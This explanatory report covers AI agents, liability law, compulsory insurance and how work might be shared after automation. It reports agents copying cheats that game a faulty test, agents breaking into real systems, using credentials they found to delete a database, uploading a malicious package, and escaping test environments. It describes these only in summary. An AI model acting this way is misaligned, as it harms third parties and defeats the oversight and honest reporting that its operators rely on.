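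When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code that labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Agents may have treated the label as permission, or they may have copied the cheat because it worked and every honest solution had failed the test. The labels did matter, because copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

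Catching cheats did not stop agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, although the reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats they saw. A firm that counted only the approved cheats would think its reviewer was almost perfect and miss that about a third of those agents had tried to get past it.

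Vaid also placed one persistent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated grew from 11 per cent in the first round after the cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. An inspector who examined only one part of such a network might find no cheating and wrongly conclude that there was none elsewhere.

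Several things reduced the problem:

- **Warnings from honest agents.** One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the system had accepted a cheat, however, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.
- **Starting afresh.** Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem. When a new agent took over with only the old one's notes, 39 per cent did, close to the 32 per cent among agents whose first problem had an empty record.
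- **The choice of model.** Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

The experiments used only programming problems with a test that honest code could not pass, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Agents can also start cheating on their own. When teams learned that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Nobody yet knows how often this happens in companies that use teams of agents.

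### The backlog of software flaws

In computer security, AI already produces more than people can check. On CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, language models' scores rose from under 20 per cent at the start of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In April 2026 the company started Project Glasswing, which uses its models to search important software for exploitable flaws. By October the models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. Anthropic said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

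Few of the flaws that people did review have led to a repair. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports an analysis of Anthropic's public ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. By 2 November the total number of findings had reached 37,966, and the ledger listed 7,349 of them:

| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
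| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers but not fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Two months earlier, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202 fixed flaws and 2,096 that had been reported but not fixed. Over those two months, the backlog more than doubled to 4,866, and maintainers fixed 15 flaws. At that rate, they would need more than 50 years to clear the backlog.

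The true picture is probably better than that. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can see only the flaws in open-source software, whose code is public. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco also take part in the project, and the flaws they quietly fix in their own products don't appear in the ledger. Some of the delay comes from writing and releasing fixes, not from checking whether a flaw is real.

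Still, somebody has to read each report, and that work is moving to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. He analysed 34, partly with AI tools, and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low severity. Maintainers could also ask AI to write the repairs, but they would then have to check those too, as the six difficult flaws showed.

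## Who is responsible when automated production causes harm?

A firm that had to pay for all the harm its agents caused would have a strong reason to check their work, but it is often unclear whether a firm has to pay when an agent does something nobody asked for. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a case in Australia in which a user asked an AI agent for a place in a full gym class, and the agent allegedly broke into the booking system and removed another customer. If an agent removed a patient from a hospital's operating list in the same way, the patient could die. The user would not have asked for a break-in, the developer might never have heard of the hospital, and the hospital would have left its system open to attack.

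### Negligence

Under the law of negligence, people and companies pay for harm that they cause by failing to take reasonable care. AI developers already owe this duty to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, as Lawfare explains, and not only to their customers. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test that courts and economists still use. Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

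B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the harm. Skipping the $50 check on plans for gas repairs would be negligent, because the check prevents an expected harm of $120 per plan. A firm that skipped it would have to pay for the damage.

With agents, the probability of harm, P, is hard to estimate. Few people would have expected a request for a gym class to end in hacking. But a victim usually has to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and each incident makes this easier to show. Monroy warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected behaviour by an AI system as foreseeable, and as evidence of poor safeguards.

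A victim may not need to understand the software to prove fault. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone.

Hawthorne argues in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that reasonable care may not eliminate the risk. If an agent causes one serious accident in every 10,000 uses even when everybody is careful, nobody has been negligent and the victims bear the loss.

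### Product liability

Under a rule called strict liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. If a kettle explodes, the injured customer must prove that the kettle was defective but not that the manufacturer was careless.

American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and treated the app as a product for her claims about its design. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed the decision. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would apply product liability law to AI systems nationwide.

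A defect in an AI agent would be hard to define. A kettle that explodes has clearly departed from its design, but it is harder to tell when an agent has, because customers buy it to find its own way to do a task. The deployer also influences what the agent does by choosing its instructions and what it can access.

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent had a problem with a password or similar credential, found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete the database's storage. Anthropic had trained the model, Cursor had built the agent, and PocketOS had left a powerful credential where the agent could find it. Each company could plausibly have prevented the loss.

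### Employers' liability and professional duty

An employer pays for the wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and trained them well. If a bakery's driver injures a cyclist through careless driving, the bakery pays. Under a similar rule for AI agents, victims would not have to prove that the deployer was careless. But the rule requires a wrong by the employee, and in law only a person can be careless or intend harm.

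One solution is to ask whether an AI agent's action would have been unlawful if a human had done it. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* calls this the fictive approach. Under this approach, a bakery whose agent hacked a supplier would be liable just as if a clerk had done it at work. An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee was pursuing private business, but that defence would rarely apply to an agent, which has no private business.

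Courts and legislators have already rejected some attempts to blame the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. Victims must still prove the rest of their case, including negligence where the claim depends on it. Rutherford (2026), in *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice*, counts the law among the risks for companies that deploy agents.

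Professionals have a further duty to use the skill expected of their profession. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case after one of them used ChatGPT and filed citations to court decisions that did not exist. The other two hadn't used it but had put their names to the documents without checking them.

The lawyers could have looked up the citations in a few minutes, but a radiologist may have no quick way to check an AI system that reads scans better than she does. A patient could sue her for following the system when it was wrong, or for overruling it when it was right. If following the system becomes normal practice, she will usually meet her professional duty by agreeing with it, and her signature will give patients little extra protection.

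### Hacking without a human hacker

Liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, depends on intent. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, and no court has yet decided whether a company commits a crime when its agents do this. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (*AI Gone Rogue*, 2026) argue that OpenAI or a company in a similar position could be liable for recklessness, because it turned off safeguards on a capable model that had a route to outside networks.

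The argument for criminal liability relies partly on the conviction of Robert Morris, who released a self-copying program in 1988 that spread and caused damage without further instructions from him. The comparison is imperfect because Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI wanted its models to stay inside the test. The recklessness provision cited in the argument covers someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and recklessly damages it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks a criminal case would probably fail, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026).

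Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an AI agent could do something for which a person would be prosecuted, and that existing law might not be able to hold anyone liable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The Trump administration nevertheless prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. There are few precedents on who should pay for a rogue agent's actions or how careful its developer has to be (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

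Members of Congress have proposed several changes:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities.
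- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, explains.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies report certain incidents to the government and preserve technical records, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu.

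Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, suggested a compromise to a Senate subcommittee in September. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm would let victims of cyberattacks by agents sue both developers and deployers, but would reserve strict liability for serious injuries and deaths. If an agent shut down a hospital's power and a patient was seriously injured or died, the family would not have to prove carelessness, but the customer who lost his place in the gym class might have to.

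Even a clear right to sue has little effect if nobody uses it. Hugging Face's chief executive has no plans to sue OpenAI, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, which may lead to cases that don't require the victim to sue.

Liability can also discourage companies from reporting their mistakes. On 9 October a White House task force warned AI companies that it would not tolerate late reports of incidents. In November it urged agencies to limit regulatory penalties for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Such a policy may reveal more incidents, and it needn't reduce what victims can claim in court.

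### European law

The EU regulates human oversight through its AI Act and compensation through its revised Product Liability Directive. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The developer must also help that person avoid trusting the system too readily.

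Article 26 requires a deployer, such as a bank that uses AI to assess loans, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend use if the system may pose a serious risk.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The new date for stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

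The Product Liability Directive applies sooner, to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the original wording, which had left out 9 December itself. According to Product Law Perspective (2026), older products stay under the previous rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones. Developers change AI systems often, so many may soon come under the new rules.

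The Directive treats software as a product, according to the European Parliament's official summary. The law firm Reed Smith says that a missing security update can count as a defect and that companies can't exclude their liability by contract. A victim still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. But a court can presume a defect if the company withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose, or if a defect is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

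A developer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence. Once companies have published accounts of agents breaking into real systems, a developer whose agent does the same can hardly call the behaviour undiscoverable, even if it surprised the developer.

Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the Directive, and it doesn't cover purely financial losses. A baker injured by a defective AI system can claim, but if the system ruins her company's accounts, the company must rely on its contract or on national negligence law. The EU had planned an AI Liability Directive to help with claims based on fault, but the European Commission withdrew it, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes.

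The postponement of the AI Act also temporarily weakens the Directive. Under the Directive, a court must presume a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm that occurred. Until December 2027, a borrower or job applicant injured by a high-risk system can't use a breach of Article 14 of the AI Act to trigger that presumption.

### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system causes harm, a person working near it often takes the blame before anyone examines the company behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they shield the technology and its makers from blame, much as a car's crumple zone shields the people inside from the force of a crash. In a 2019 article, Elish applied the idea to the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where public criticism focused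 on the operators and pilots even though the design of the systems had contributed.

In 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but failed to classify her correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

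Vasquez was partly to blame, since she could probably have avoided the crash by watching the road. But Uber had relied on one person to stay alert for hours while a machine drove, a task people do badly.

In August 2025, a Miami jury divided the blame for a woman's death between Tesla and a driver. His Tesla was on Autopilot and killed her after he looked down for his phone. The jury found him 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million to punish the company.

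Users can be moral crumple zones too. Google argued before a German court that people could check its AI search summaries and knew not to trust them blindly. The court rejected this argument in June 2026 and held Google liable for the summaries' content, according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026). If the court had accepted it, a warning at the bottom of the screen could have shifted responsibility from the company that wrote the software to millions of people who had no control over it.

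### What a fair duty requires

It is unfair to blame people for harm they had no real chance to prevent. A nurse who supervises an automated drug pump can prevent an overdose only if:

- the pump gives her enough information to see that something is wrong;
- she has time to notice and respond;
- she has the competence to recognise a dangerous dose;
- she has the power to stop the pump.

All four conditions are necessary, so moderate weaknesses in each compound. If each holds in 90 per cent of emergencies, independently of the others, all four hold in only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent. The nurse could then do nothing about roughly a third of the overdoses, however conscientious she was.

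The AI Act's oversight duties cover information, competence and the power to stop a system, but they don't mention time. A hospital might argue that a trained nurse with a stop button meets the requirements even if she has to watch 40 pumps at once. A court could reply that she lacks the "support" the Act requires. A clearer rule would require the hospital to show that its staff can handle the number of cases it gives them, for example by timing them on realistic tests.

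If the nurse had all four and ignored an alarm, she should share the blame. Otherwise, the main responsibility should pass to whoever left her without the means to act. That might be the developer if the alarm failed, or the hospital if it assigned her too many patients. The same reasoning applies to the official who approves a benefits decision. His signature is evidence that he saw the file, but it doesn't show that he could have found the mistake in the two minutes he had.

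### A company that can't pay

Liability doesn't deter a firm from risking more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a small firm with $100,000 in assets uses an AI agent to control chemical deliveries. Each year there is a 1 per cent chance of an accident that causes $10 million of harm, so the expected harm is $100,000 a year. A $20,000 safeguard would eliminate the risk. But the firm can lose no more than its $100,000 in assets, so its own expected loss is only $1,000 a year.

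The safeguard is clearly worthwhile for society, but the firm can lose only its $100,000 if the accident happens. Its expected payment is 1 per cent of that, or $1,000, so it rejects the safeguard. Strict liability makes no difference, because it removes the need to prove carelessness but leaves the firm with too little money to pay for the harm.

Many countries require drivers to have insurance for a similar reason. If the law also required this firm to be insured, and the insurer charged exactly what it expected to pay out, the firm's annual costs would be:

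| Insurance required | Expected cost without the safeguard | Cost with the safeguard | The firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $20,000 | Rejects the safeguard |
| $1 million | About $11,000 | $20,000 | Rejects the safeguard |
| $10 million | $100,000 | $20,000 | Buys the safeguard |

With $1 million of cover, the firm pays a $10,000 premium and still risks its own assets if a claim exceeds the cover. Compulsory insurance therefore changes the firm's decision only if the required cover is large enough.

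The insurer must also be able to tell whether the safeguard works. If it can't and charges every firm $100,000, a firm that buys the $20,000 safeguard pays $120,000 and gains nothing. Insurers would probably inspect their customers' systems and could demand the tests and records that a busy board might neglect.

AI agents are harder to insure than drivers because many of them can fail at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms that use AI agents, each with a 1% chance a year of causing a $10 million accident. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year, costing $100 million. If the firms all use the same model and share a fault, it may pay nothing for decades and then owe $10 billion at once. The average cost is the same, but an insurer with far less than $10 billion would go bankrupt and leave most of the victims unpaid.

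Making the developer liable could be cheaper. If the developer could build the safeguard into the agent once for $5 million, the cost would be $5,000 for each of the 1,000 firms, a quarter of what each would pay separately. Without the safeguard, a wealthy developer would expect to pay $100 million a year in compensation, so it would build the safeguard and raise the agent's price.

An AI developer can't see everything its customers do. If the developer paid for every accident, a chemical firm using its AI agent would have less reason to maintain its valves or limit what the agent could control. Sharing liability gives both companies a reason to take care. Victims could claim the full amount from either company, and the two could then argue over their shares.

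Some accidents could bankrupt even a large developer. Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages in smaller cases where a much larger disaster could have happened. Suppose an agent's mistake cost a water company $1 million and had a one-in-1,000 chance of poisoning a city, which would have cost $100 billion. A court might order the developer to pay $101 million, which is the water company's loss plus the $100 million expected cost of the disaster. The developer would then have a financial reason to prevent a disaster it could never pay for. The proposal's weakness is that somebody has to estimate the probability of the disaster, and each side would hire experts to give a different answer.

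### Anthropic's test incidents

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. Responsibility for them is hard to trace, even though the company published a detailed account. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three. The models had to find secret information on a fictional company's computers. Anthropic had written in its instructions that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

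In the most serious case for its victim, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. They stole credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude used to get further into its systems. In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

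No employee ordered these attacks, and nobody was watching the runs as they happened. A later review by Anthropic found that each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a person with live information and the power to stop a run would probably have had time to do so. Blaming a junior tester would make little sense, because the companies had failed to give anyone the job of watching.

Responsibility falls first on the organisations that set up the tests. Irregular built the environments, and Anthropic used them without verifying that they were sealed. Anthropic also chose to run the models without the safeguards in its public products, which made an open internet connection more dangerous. Under Learned Hand's test, the case for negligence looks fairly strong, since checking the connection takes little effort and a capable hacking system can do a lot of damage. The companies could reply that intrusions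 were rare, since Anthropic found only six among 141,006 runs in its first review, or about one in 23,500, but a company that does so many runs should expect even rare failures to occur.

Anthropic's explanation changed in September, which affects how blame should be divided. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because Claude appeared to believe it was in a simulation. After more tests, the company concluded that Claude had disregarded evidence that the internet was real and had acted recklessly. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs of real harm, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

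A faulty connection is a problem for both companies, but only Anthropic trained the models. If the case went to court, Irregular could use the September findings to argue for a smaller share of the responsibility. Anthropic could reply that a sealed environment would have prevented every incident, however the models behaved.

The victims could not have worked this out for themselves. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions. Anthropic itself found the fourth incident, from January, only in August, while gathering records for an outside investigation by METR. A company that wanted to avoid paying could have kept quiet, which is a good argument for compulsory reporting and independent access to records.

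Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That commits it to fixing its procedures, but a court would still have to decide who owed money. A victim might also struggle to find a law that covers the harm. The hacking law requires intent, American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, and the EU's new Directive doesn't compensate companies.

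The repairs could help future victims by clarifying what reasonable care means. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists practices the company now expects from outside testers of models with reduced safeguards. They should confirm before each test that the environment is isolated, state which systems are in scope, and monitor the model live so that they can end a run that leaves that scope. American courts generally don't let victims use repairs made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence. But if most of the industry adopts these practices, a company that ignores them will find it hard to defend itself after a later accident.

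In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the same model, Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions after the institute deliberately gave it internet access. Nobody could blame a misunderstanding about the connection, so responsibility depended on whether the institute had set and enforced suitable limits, and whether Anthropic had told the institute enough about how the model might behave.

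### Registering agents or making them legal persons

If every AI agent carried an identity linked to a responsible person or company, as Hadfield and Koh suggest, victims would know whom to sue. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would create a federal registry of trusted agents and require them to put their users' interests first, as fiduciaries must, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*.

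Registration would work best for ordinary business, where a mill could refuse orders from unregistered agents, much as a bank refuses customers without identification. It would do less to identify an agent that was breaking into a system. Claude Mythos 5 used a disposable email address to open the account from which it uploaded its package. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its systems days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. Records kept by developers and data centres would help more in such cases, because an agent needs compute even when it hides its identity.

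A more radical proposal is to make the agent itself a legal person. Companies already have this status, which lets them own property, make contracts and pay damages. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a similar status for the most sophisticated robots, and more than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics objected in an open letter the following year.

Critics of making AI agents themselves liable for harm worried mainly that it would let manufacturers escape responsibility. Suppose an agent earns $2 million for its owner, keeps $50,000 in its own account and then causes $10 million of harm. If only the agent is liable, the victims share $50,000 and the owner keeps the $2 million. Punishing the agent might achieve nothing, because bankruptcy won't deter it unless its developer has trained it to avoid losing money.

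Supporters of making AI agents legal persons can reply that owners already limit their losses by setting up companies. But a company's directors can be personally liable for their actions, and courts sometimes make owners pay if they abuse the company structure. An agent with no human directors would remove some of those protections. The law could require the agent to hold $10 million of insurance, but then the insurance would protect victims, rather than the agent's legal status, and the law could require the same insurance of the owner without creating a new legal person.

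LawAI describes a narrower alternative in which agents would have legal duties but not necessarily rights. A court could then find that an agent had broken the law even if no human intended the act, which would close the gap Weil describes. The agent would not need to own anything, and a separate rule could make its deployer or developer pay. The fictive approach could achieve much the same result without giving agents duties.

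Legal personality might be more useful for an agent with no identifiable owner. Someone could release an agent anonymously, and it could earn money online and rent its own compute. Its bank account might then be the only source of compensation, and a court would need a legal way to seize the money. But the agent could move the money before the court acted, which would leave its compute provider as the easiest party to find.

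## How could the remaining work and the income from automated production be shared?

People can lose their livelihoods to an AI system that works perfectly, and no court will award them damages for that. If machines take over most paid work, the people who depended on it will need a share of the remaining work, another source of income, or both. The size of the problem depends on how quickly jobs and wages disappear.

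### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modelled three possible futures for the United States in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. Their model gives each task to labour or capital, whichever is cheaper. The main inputs are the share of tasks AI can do, how widely firms use it, how much it raises productivity, and how often it replaces a worker instead of helping one.

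AI directly affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62.4 per cent of workers. All other occupations, such as electrician and cook, form a second group. As AI automates cognitive tasks, pay in cognitive occupations falls gradually and some workers lose their jobs. Many then have to look for work in the second group, but the move may take a long time, for example when a software engineer has to become an electrician.

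| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
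| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults about what they expected from AI and fed the answers into the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario.

Data from 2026 can't yet show which scenario is closest, because the three hardly differ before 2028. Peter McCrory, a co-author of the paper, saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market in July, according to Fortune (2026). That fits both the modest scenario and the early stages of the extreme one.

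Even the extreme scenario describes a transition, not an economy with AGI. It stops at 2030, largely because it leaves out advances in robotics. Electricians and cooks do well in it because AI can't do their work and workers in their occupations have become scarce. Under AGI, machines could do that work too.

The extreme scenario produces enough wealth to compensate cognitive workers for their losses. If output without AI were $100, they would earn about $37 of it. With AI, output would be $132, but they would earn only $26. A transfer of about $12, or 9 per cent of output, would make up their loss and leave everyone else with about $95, compared with $63 without AI. The United States spends roughly that share of its output on Social Security and Medicare combined. Most of the money would have to come from the owners of capital, because their income would be 81 per cent higher than without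 AI, while total pay would hardly change.

Compensating workers is harder if AI replaces them without making production much cheaper. In one less favourable version of the model, GDP ends up only 7.2 per cent higher than without AI, and protecting the incomes of cognitive workers would use up 84 per cent of the gain.

The unemployment figures also depend on how quickly pay adjusts. If employers in the extreme scenario could cut pay immediately, overall unemployment would be only 3.1 per cent, but cognitive workers would earn 42 per cent less than without AI. Policies that respond to unemployment might not address this loss of pay. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for example, would make expanded unemployment insurance the priority if unemployment reached 10 per cent. With flexible pay, unemployment might never reach that level, and the insurance would not help people who had kept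 their jobs on much lower wages.

### Nostalgic jobs

A government could try to keep people employed even if machines did their jobs better. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) uses the term "nostalgic jobs" for work where an employer hires people merely because they are human, although machines would be cheaper and more effective. A barista whose customers come for a chat might have such a job, and it can survive without government help because those customers pay for it. Public money is harder to justify for jobs that neither customers nor employers want.

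Korinek and Juelfs calculate how a society could divide work and income to maximise total welfare. They find that society should phase out work as machines produce more and human labour earns less. It should start with people who produce little and get little satisfaction from their jobs, because they give up least by stopping. Welfare systems that make poorly paid people work for their benefits do the opposite.

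Put simply, an hour of work is worthwhile if

p + a + e > v,

where p is the value of what the worker produces, a is the value to her of the company, routine and purpose that the job provides, e is the benefit to other people, and v is the value of an hour of free time.

Suppose an assistant in an automated library adds $4 an hour to what the machines would produce without her, and values an hour of free time at $15. If she gets $12 an hour of enjoyment from the job, she will work for a wage of $4, as long as she has another income to live on. If she gets only $9 of enjoyment, she will stay at home. But if her company is also worth $3 an hour to lonely visitors, society loses when she stays at home, because the total benefit of her work is $16 an hour (4 + 9 + 3) and her free time is worth $15. A subsidy of $3 an hour would be enough for her to take the job.

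Korinek and Juelfs prefer an unconditional income to one that depends on working. People who enjoy their jobs could keep them. They would have the government encourage work only if working benefited others, or if people underestimated how much good it did them. They expect society to eventually find better ways than work to provide those benefits.

This conclusion depends on how highly people would value having so much free time. People who have always worked may misjudge this, but research on people without jobs gives some idea of what to expect.

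### How people fare without paid work

*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the unemployed, retirees, lottery winners and other groups. Unemployment usually harms mental health and life satisfaction more than the lost income can explain. After plant closures in Denmark, workers who lost their jobs were 79 per cent more likely to die in that year, and still 11 per cent more likely 20 years later. Yet more than 90 per cent of American retirees are satisfied with their lives, and in one study about 70 per cent of people had little change in wellbeing when they retired.

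The review identifies three factors that help explain such differences, one of which is choice. Between 20 and 30 per cent of retirees feel they were forced to stop working, and this group reports worse physical and mental health than voluntary retirees, even after researchers allow for differences in income and earlier health. Mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job were worse off than mothers who worked out of necessity but would have preferred to stay at home.

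Another factor is whether people can find the other benefits of work elsewhere. The psychologist Marie Jahoda listed five: structure for the day, social contact, status, regular activity and a shared purpose. Older people who volunteer for as little as an hour a week tend to be healthier and more satisfied, though healthy people may also be more likely to volunteer. The benefits to memory and other mental abilities are harder to replace. Studies that compare countries with different retirement ages find that early retirement causes these abilities to decline.

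The third factor is the surrounding society, including its attitude to work and its support for people without jobs. When unemployed Germans reached retirement age, their life satisfaction rose significantly, although their income and daily routine had barely changed. They had apparently suffered because they were supposed to have a job. Unemployment also does less psychological harm when a person's partner or neighbours are out of work too. Losing a job might therefore hurt less if nearly everyone stopped working than if only one profession did. Financial support matters as well. Plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have stronger safety nets.

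Lottery winners show what people do when they can better afford to stop working. In American and Swedish studies, 85 to 89 per cent of winners kept working. The average Swedish prize was just under $400,000, which is too little for most people to retire on, but the Americans who kept working had won an average of $5.2 million. Many of the Swedish winners worked shorter hours or took a few weeks of unpaid leave. All of the winners lived in societies where most adults worked, so people might choose differently after AGI.

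Chan and colleagues conclude that a basic income would fall well short of protecting people's wellbeing, but they inferred this from research on other groups and left studies of basic income out of their review. In an Australian study they cite, financial strain predicted unemployed people's wellbeing better than the loss of any of the benefits of work that Jahoda identified. Income therefore seems to be the most important thing to replace, though it may not be enough.

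### Sharing 10,000 hours of work

Suppose 1,000 people in a town each work 40 hours a week at $30 an hour. Machines then take over three-quarters of the work, so employers need only 10,000 hours a week instead of 40,000. They could employ 250 people full-time and leave the other 750 without work, or employ all 1,000 for ten hours each. Sharing the work equally would prevent unemployment, but each person would earn $300 a week instead of $1,200.

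The town's employers could not always afford to replace the lost wages. If a machine costs $20 for each hour of work it replaces, employers save $300,000 a week, a third of the $900,000 in lost wages. If it costs $2, they save $840,000. Cheaper machines therefore leave employers more money to compensate workers, though they also make those workers easier to replace.

With machines at $2 an hour, the town could combine work and income in several ways:

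| Policy | Result for the 1,000 people | Extra cost each week | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter hours, with 60% of lost pay replaced | Each works 10 hours and receives $840 | $540,000 | Taxpayers |
| Job guarantee | 250 work for employers and 750 for the state, each for $1,200 | $900,000, plus supervision and materials | Taxpayers |
| Wage subsidy | All keep their old jobs and pay | $840,000 | Taxpayers |
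| Required human staffing | All keep their old jobs and pay | $840,000 | Employers and customers |

Employers could share the remaining work by cutting hours instead of jobs, as they do under Germany's short-time work scheme, Kurzarbeit. The state replaces part of the lost pay, usually 60 per cent for people without children. The scheme helped Germany avoid a rise in unemployment in the 2008 financial crisis, according to AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition*. German factories expected their orders to return, but work that machines have taken over may never come back, so a temporary payment would have to become permanent.

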